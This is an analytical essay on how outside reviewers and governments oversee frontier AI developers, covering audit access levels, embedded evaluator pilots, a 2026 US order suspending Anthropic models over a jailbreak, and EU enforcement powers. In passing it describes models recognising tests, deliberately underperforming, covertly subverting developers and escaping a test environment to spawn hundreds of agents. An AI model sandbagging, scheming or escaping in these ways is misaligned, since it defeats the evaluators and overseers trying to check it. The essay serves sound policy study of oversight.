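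A similar study of AI developers could not easily detect an effect either. The federal trial of workplace inspections covered more than 13,000 workplaces and still did not produce a clear result. If ten frontier developers each had a 5% chance of a serious violation in a given year, 60% of years would have no violations. If a new rule halved each developer's risk, 78% of years would have none, and it would take many years to detect the difference.

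A more practical lesson is to collect information that doesn't depend on the developer or on the inspectors' own activity. Olken's study used holes dug in the road, and the California study used insurance claims instead of the companies' injury logs. The closest AI equivalent to the Danish system of reports from employers and banks would be a rule requiring cloud companies to tell the regulator about very large training runs. This would make it hard for developers that rent their computers to hide a run, but a developer with its own data centres would still be reporting on itself. The reports also wouldn't show whether the model was safe.

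## How much access have outside reviewers had to AI developers?

Finding out whether a model is safe requires outside review, and developers have nearly always set the terms of that review. In 2026, some developers gave reviewers much more access than before. OpenAI also promised more access than its reviewers have received so far.

### What a reviewer can learn at each level

With "black-box" access, a reviewer sends the model questions and reads its answers, as a customer would. This can prove that a model is capable of something dangerous, but it is poor evidence that a model isn't, since the reviewer may have asked the wrong questions or the model may have recognised the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from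 a test about how a model will behave in other settings.

"White-box" access lets a reviewer examine the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs, and "gray-box" access lets them examine part of this. Seeing inside the model can help a reviewer detect that it is deliberately doing badly on a test. The reviewer may also get a version without safeguards, which shows the worst the model could do if the safeguards failed.

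Training records show what the developer rewarded and how earlier versions of the model behaved. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deception and wants deeper access for itself, but the point about timing holds whoever does the testing. Staff can tell reviewers what the records don't show, such as whether the company still follows its written procedures when a release date is close.

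Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | Time and access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
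| AAL-2 | Months; some internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Sloppy safety work, cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

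An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated the developer's tests and that the developer had followed its release procedure. An auditor needs at least AAL-3 to vouch that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

At the first two levels, the auditor has to assume that the developer isn't actively deceiving it. Such an audit can catch a careless company but probably not one that is skilled at resisting oversight. Even an accurate finding can mislead if the auditor examined a public model with strong safeguards while the company's staff were using a riskier one.

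In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing practice at AAL-1. They recommended AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers and thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 if heavy investment began soon. Their very rough cost estimates range from $300,000 for the cheapest AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year, which a large developer should be able to afford.

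Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. They cite the standards under which financial auditors qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, when they can't get enough evidence. This would give a reviewer with no legal powers a kind of sanction, but only if its contract lets it disclose the refusal publicly.

### Governments and the Mythos models

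For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, got access to developers' most capable internal models and the models' raw "chains of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The developers also explained how they used and monitored AI internally. But each developer approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, so METR could learn much more than it could publish.

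According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026), the British and American government institutes that test models before release could not verify that OpenAI's new model was safe. OpenAI also had no obligation to act on their findings.

By May, the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access to the model. The model had started a debate about AI and hacking, and Anthropic had limited it to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

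Anthropic may not have refused the Commission access to Mythos, because the Commission may never have asked for it. When a journalist asked whether it had, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question. The Commission also hadn't decided which of its bodies would receive OpenAI's model, and Regnier didn't specify how it would keep such a model secure. A developer could reasonably want those answers before handing over a model that is good at breaking into computers. The Commission could only keep talking, because its power to compel access didn't take effect until August.

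The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September, to the institute, and that people in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that Anthropic had given similar American bodies access and had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

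On the public evidence, Anthropic refused access. It broke no legal duty, and it does not seem to have singled out the British. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access.

Three weeks later the institute was excluded again, for a different reason. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A developer that agrees to such a request isn't avoiding oversight, because it is letting its own government examine the model before another government does.

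A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it might also explain Mythos 5.1, though the reported request concerned only the later models. The policy doesn't necessarily exclude the British institute, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

The institute could not insist in either case, because its testing depends on voluntary arrangements with developers. It also could not test Mythos 5.1 as a paying customer after the launch, because Anthropic released the model only to partners it had approved.

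### Evaluators inside the company

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigate. They initially had two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated as significantly worse than a human's. More time would have improved their work even without more documents. They were able to say in their report that they had run short of time.

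METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

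In September, Anthropic pledged to let "embedded evaluators" work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They would observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Taken literally, this would come close to AAL-3, at which auditors can examine any system and read internal messages about safety. It also went further than the White House Accord later that month, in which companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

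Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Gujarat's pollution auditors risked only their next audit by being honest, whereas Accenture could also lose its other business with Anthropic. Anthropic says that standards for access, reporting and funding are still unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

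### The terms of OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.
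- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than an audit. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment.

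Apollo and Transluce have published the most about their terms. The table compares these with the terms of the summer pilot.

| | METR and Redwood, summer | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Material | Internal code and documents | Evidence on agreed claims, for specific models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts |
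| People | Some technical staff | Only employees OpenAI has authorised | OpenAI must approve Transluce's own team |
| Publication | Broad summary, with redactions | Two reports, with redactions | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Can it disclose the limits? | Not the redactions | Yes | Yes, including refused requests |

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. These grounds are sensible on paper, but OpenAI initially decides whether they apply, and Apollo can't easily check a claim about a document it hasn't seen.

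The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI selects them. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to complain to them about OpenAI would therefore have to do so with the company's knowledge.

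Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this term in his newsletter, thezvi. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, and the logs for that week fall outside the agreed period. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could not report the outage, but it could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions.

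Transluce may ask for more access during its six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, so OpenAI can't punish a harsh report by withholding a fee, but it could still withhold access for the larger assessment they plan for early 2027.

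OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some of these terms. Reuters reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. Company devices that stay on the premises protect secrets without preventing any test, much like the secured room for examining model weights. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but much less for a finding that the company had ignored its own rules.

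The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Transluce can study at least one such model but can share its findings only with OpenAI.

None of this access is comparable to an employee's, and Transluce says so about its own. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

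OpenAI said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks they may well satisfy the Accord but fall short of Altman's pledge. This seems right, since OpenAI committed to much less under the Accord than Altman pledged.

### The dispute with Apollo

The disagreement became public in early December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

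OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. According to the news site Infobae, he said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and had contact with staff. Apollo could also ask for more.

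Both accounts could be accurate. A reinforcement learning run, however large, is one part of one model's training, and the two sides may disagree mainly about whether reviewing it is the first stage of the work or all of it.

It matters because of what Apollo set out to test. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

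1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out a tendency to subvert them.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect subversive reasoning.

Records of one training run are good evidence on the first claim, at least for that stage of that model's training. They can help assess the second and fourth if Apollo can also query the model and test the monitors. They can't settle the third, which depends on what models did when employees used them for work. In a memo, Nightingale called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

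Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae. OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement was wrong, either. Without a known refusal, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI narrowed the assessment after agreeing to it, read an ambiguous agreement in its own favour, or started with one run and meant to add others. Starting with one run and planning more would only be a delay, but narrowing an agreed assessment would be resistance in the ordinary sense, even though no law required OpenAI to give Apollo anything.

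Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a protection that METR and Redwood lacked in the summer. Apollo can ask for more access, complain, or publish a report in which it declines to reach a conclusion. Unlike the European Commission, it can't make OpenAI hand anything over.

An inconclusive report would put some pressure on OpenAI, but readers would have to judge whether the company had something to hide or was only protecting its secrets. That would be easier if Apollo published a log with the date of each request, OpenAI's answer and the reason it gave, as Transluce has largely promised to do. The log would also leave the two sides much less to dispute about what happened.

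## What happened when governments held models back?

Unlike Apollo, a government can take a model off the market. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, three days earlier. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

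On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take the warning seriously.

Accounts of the next day differ. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* describes about a day of calls in which officials tried to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily. The White House adviser David Sacks said they had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. But Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a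 national security threat. These accounts may be compatible, since Amodei argued on the calls that the jailbreak was narrow, and Anthropic could have discussed it for hours without realising that a shutdown would follow.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Even so, Anthropic would have risked breaking the order by guessing which users were American.

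### Was the model dangerous?

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not give specific details of the danger. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a second reason, that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report relied on one anonymous source, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

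Katie Moussouris, a security expert on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the research behind the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the model had only found flaws in code, fixed them and tested the fixes, as defenders do every day. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the order, arguing that other models, including Chinese ones, could do the same things, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

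Anthropic later tested that argument. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the research included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and that every model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce it.

None of this evidence is fully independent. Anthropic gave Moussouris the paper, and she wrote that the colleagues who signed the letter had not read the paper. But on the public evidence the critics have the better case, because the government could easily have refuted the claim about weaker models if it was false.

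Whether that makes the order a mistake depends on the test for intervening. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possible tests. The first is whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, and Fable apparently added little. The second is only whether the model has a dangerous capability. Hoefer takes the second test seriously because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. But it would cover nearly every frontier model, and the government restricted only Anthropic's. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. That is an argument about added risk, so officials have to answer the critics' evidence.

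The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who chats with a model never receives its weights or code, and that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, but under its own rules, merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

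Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign staff work on it again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to selected organisations, as Anthropic had intended.

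Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the company's pledges in the letter that ended the controls.

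The order therefore changed Anthropic's conduct within three weeks. The promises of access may well matter more than the classifier, since they apply to future models. But the government got those promises by withholding a product from hundreds of millions of people, and it is unclear whether asking would have been enough.

### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on vetting new models. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted early users. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explained that the executive order explicitly disclaimed any authority to require licences for AI models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*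 (2026) reported that critics said the export controls on Anthropic amounted to licensing anyway.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the executive order's path, S&P Global (2026) reported. He was answering a congressman who had asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler also said that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence decision, doesn't need sign-off from other departments.

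This is much cruder than Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. The government moved from a request that Anthropic withdraw a model to a near-total shutdown in about a day, with no fine or formal warning in between. A developer might still ignore a small request if it doubts that officials would repeat such a drastic step, but otherwise it has a strong reason to agree to almost anything.

### Did OpenAI learn from Anthropic's example?

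When OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, two White House offices cited security concerns and asked it to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and launched a limited preview on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

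The timing and OpenAI's explanation both suggest general deterrence. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, but considered it the strongest path to broader availability. A company that had just seen a competitor lose its best model would probably reason the same way.

There are other plausible explanations:

- OpenAI was already showing the government its plans and its models' capabilities, so it might have agreed in May as well.
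- It may have had its own worries about hackers using the model. In April, Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected companies without any order to do so.
- Agreeing was cheap. OpenAI expected to release the model widely within weeks, and it did not have to take anything away from existing customers.
- It may have wanted good relations with an administration that was feuding with its main competitor.

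Outsiders can't separate these motives because there is no earlier request to compare with. The threat was probably part of the reason the companies complied, since OpenAI openly disliked the process but went along with it. Both companies apparently also accepted the White House's later request to hold models back from British testers. The evidence of deterrence would be stronger if a developer delayed a risky launch or fixed a safeguard before any official contacted it.

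The order may also have made developers warier of outside testing. It followed a report by a business partner that had tested the model's safeguards. A developer that fears a shutdown over a minor finding has a reason to let fewer outsiders test its models, or to keep quiet about what they find. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government.

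### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy had held back a model three years earlier. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante found no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train the model, and objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI gave people more information about how it used their data, let them object to its use in training, and introduced an age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The suspension lasted about four weeks, longer than Fable's, but both OpenAI and the public knew what OpenAI had to do to end it.

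In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine while it considered the case, then annulled it in March 2026. The Garante's earlier block had led OpenAI to change its service within a month, whereas the fine took more than a year and a half. The speed of a block also makes mistakes more serious, because the damage is done long before a court can correct it.

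### When may a developer fight back?

Anthropic objected publicly to the June order but obeyed it within hours. If Sacks's account is right, the company had earlier refused a request to withdraw Fable, but that request had no legal force. Anthropic gave officials its reasons and does not seem to have hidden anything from them, so it would not have broken a rule against resistance. Refusing might have been unwise, but an official who wants a company to obey should have to issue an order that somebody can review.

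Anthropic went to court in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. It had declined contract terms allowing the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes" because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a national security label generally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), this was reportedly the first public use of the label against an American company.

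Anthropic filed one lawsuit in California and a narrower one in a federal appeals court in Washington. A federal judge paused the designation with a preliminary injunction, but on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, ruling that Anthropic had not met the strict requirements for a suspension. The underlying lawsuit was still going in July.

In this dispute the Pentagon was a customer, not an inspector. Anthropic had refused to sell on certain terms, which has little to do with hiding evidence or keeping evaluators out. The military has a fair argument that a supplier shouldn't decide how it fights, but it could have bought its AI elsewhere. If a rule against resistance covered refusals to sell, officials could treat any disagreement as obstruction. The rule should cover only specific duties, such as giving access, keeping records and obeying lawful orders.

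A developer should also be free to argue that an order rests on wrong facts, exceeds the agency's powers or punishes the developer for something unrelated. The third argument is the hardest to prove. Hegseth celebrated the June order, saying it vindicated the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, while Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. Without a published standard, an outsider can't easily tell whether officials would have treated another company the same way.

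### Obey first, or wait for the court?

The two courts gave Anthropic different rulings on what should happen while a case is pending. If a developer must comply with an order while contesting it, a mistaken order does harm until a court cancels it, but if an appeal suspends the order, a dangerous model stays available until the developer loses.

The better rule depends on how costly each mistake is. Suppose that taking a model offline during an appeal would cost the developer and its customers $600 million, and that leaving a truly dangerous model online would cause $20 billion of harm. Complying first is worthwhile if

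probability that the model is dangerous × $20 billion > $600 million

This is true at any probability above 3%. If the harm would be only $1 billion, the probability has to exceed 60%. So the government can justify an immediate shutdown on weak evidence if it fears a catastrophe, but it needs strong evidence if it fears only a few more minor hacks.

Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case, familiar to export lawyers, that a fast, sweeping suspension is the cautious choice because the government can stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. But a shutdown isn't always the cautious choice for security. Moussouris argued that removing Fable and Mythos took good tools from defenders without hindering attackers. If that is right, the $600 million figure should include those losses, which could make it much larger.

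Complying first also affects how carefully the agency acts, because an agency that loses nothing from a mistaken shutdown has little reason to check its facts. Its orders therefore become less reliable over time. In the example with $1 billion of harm, immediate compliance would be sensible if 70% of orders were correct but not if only 40% were.

One solution is to let emergency orders take effect immediately but expire unless the government persuades a judge to extend them. American federal courts already treat temporary restraining orders similarly: one issued without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days. Under a 14-day limit, the order against Anthropic would have lapsed on 26 June unless the government had shown a court its evidence. The Kill Switch bill does the opposite, since the developer's petition fails if the Secretary doesn't answer it.

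Other interventions need different rules. Courts can usually suspend a fine until the appeal is decided, as happened in Italy, because paying it later does the public little harm. An order to hand over a copy of a model's weights is harder to deal with, because no court can make evaluators forget what they have seen or recover a stolen copy. The court could suspend that order but bar the developer from releasing the model in the meantime. That would protect the developer's secrets, and the developer would gain nothing by dragging out the case.

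### Power that nobody uses

Even a perfectly accurate government could have too much power over developers, according to an argument by the philosopher Philip Pettit. His book *Republicanism* (1997) describes a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes only because the master lets him, so he has to watch the master's moods and stay in his favour. Pettit calls this exposure to someone's power to interfere at will "domination", and he holds that it makes people unfree even if the power is never used.

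If Pettit is right, counting interventions can't show how much freedom a government leaves developers. An agency that can switch off any model with a private letter dominates the whole industry, even in a year when it sends no letters. Developers will try to please it. Some of what pleases officials, such as early access for testers, will make models safer. But a company could also please them by keeping quiet about government policy or accepting a contract it considers wrong, and neither would protect the public from a dangerous model.

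Pettit accepts some government interference. In later work he gives the example of a person who hands a friend the key to the drinks cupboard, with instructions to return it only at a day's notice. If the person asks for the key tonight and the friend refuses, the friend is interfering, but on terms the person set and can change. Pettit thinks law can work similarly if the people under it share control over it and can challenge its use.

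For AI, that would require a published standard for intervening, written reasons for each order and a court that can overturn it. The EU gives developers reasons and a right to be heard before it fines them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic has said it supports a government power to block unsafe models under such a process. The June order had no published standard, and the public saw the letter only because Bloomberg obtained it. A lawsuit was possible, but the dispute ended in 18 days, and courts are a weak check on such short orders if they take months to rule.

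Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reject Pettit's view and argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their account, a power that officials will almost certainly never use takes away very little freedom. If they are right, the June order mattered mainly because it raised every developer's estimate of the risk. Their view leads to similar practical advice, since published standards and courts also make arbitrary interference less likely.

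Comparing one of the world's most valuable companies to a slave is also odd. A company's freedom matters mostly because of the people who work for it or depend on its products. When the models became unavailable, the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals in his country had been using Fable. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe observed that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. American courts and published reasons would give foreign users only limited protection, because these users can't vote in the US and have few ways to challenge its decisions. But they already depended on Anthropic before the order, and if a government had no power over developers, the company would be free to cut them off itself.

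## Is the threat of intervention credible for AI developers?

The June order showed that a government can take a frontier model offline within hours. A developer thinking of obstructing an inspection has to guess whether it would face a similar response. The overseer would have to detect the obstruction, have the staff and legal power to respond, be willing to accept the consequences, and act while it still matters. If the developer puts the chance of each of these four conditions at 70%, given that the earlier ones are met, it should expect intervention only 24% of the time.

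The European Commission is the best case to examine because it has broad legal powers over models and began using them in late August.

### What the Commission can see

The Commission will always notice an outright refusal, because it will be waiting for the login details. Hidden problems are harder to detect. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their safety incidents, as the AI Act requires. But she said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) are doing. In the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI models had generated more than 700 agents.

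A penalty for withholding information can't make a company report something it hasn't noticed, so it has to come with a duty to monitor models and with sources that don't depend on the developer. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reports that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It would then rely less on developers' own test results, though it would still need them to supply the model.

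### Thirty-six people

The unit responsible for evaluating frontier models had 36 staff when the Commission's powers took effect in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official put the AI safety team at 38 of the AI Office's 145 staff. Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that the team had over 40.

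All of these figures are far below estimates of what is needed. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 went to the evaluation unit, it would have less than half the staff Pour Demain recommends.

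Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* blames slow hiring largely on the EU's rigid pay scales, which can't compete with AI companies' salaries. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two of the AI Office's staff left in 2025 for its British counterpart, which had started with more than twice the funding.

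Thirty-six people can probably still make a credible threat against one or two companies, especially if they hire outside experts. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that has pressed the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. If several of these developers resisted at once, each would have less to fear, because the unit would have to split its staff among them. Six open cases would leave six people for each.

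The Commission's legal reach is also uncertain because the Act exempts testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the rules apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face break-in. That reading is reasonable, but no court has ruled on it, and a developer with good lawyers would probably challenge it.

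### Eleven days of revenue

The maximum fine for refusing access to a model is 3% of a large developer's worldwide annual turnover. That is about 11 days of revenue:

0.03 × 365 = 10.95

Assuming the EU supplies a fifth of the company's revenue, the same fine equals 15% of its annual EU revenue, or about 55 days' worth. If the share were a tenth, the fine would equal about 110 days of EU revenue, and the company might start to question whether operating in the EU was worthwhile.

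Suppose the company with a turnover of €20 billion earns €4 billion of that in the EU, all from one model, and knows that the model has a serious flaw. If it lets evaluators in, they will find the flaw, and the Commission will keep the model off the market for six months while the company fixes it. Cooperating therefore costs €2 billion in lost sales. Refusing costs at most €600 million, even if the fine is certain, so the company refuses.

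The power to bar a model changes this. If the Commission responds to the refusal by taking the model off the market for the same six months, the company loses the €2 billion anyway and pays the fine as well. Refusing now pays only if the company thinks the chance of a bar is below 70%:

600 + (chance of a bar × 2,000) < 2,000

The fine is too small to deter this company by itself, but it lowers how likely the company must think a bar is before it is deterred. Without the fine, the Commission would have to make a bar practically certain.

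Neither penalty would deter a developer if revealing its secret would lose it more business elsewhere than the EU market is worth. If the secret is a flaw that would lead to a worldwide recall, for example, the company might prefer to lose the EU market and keep the rest. Only the developer's own government, or several governments acting together, could make refusing to reveal it unprofitable.

The fine is also capped, so a company that already expects the maximum has no financial reason to stop refusing. Daily penalties would give it a reason to stop. The table shows what they would cost if the Commission could charge 5% of average daily turnover, the rate that applies to products.

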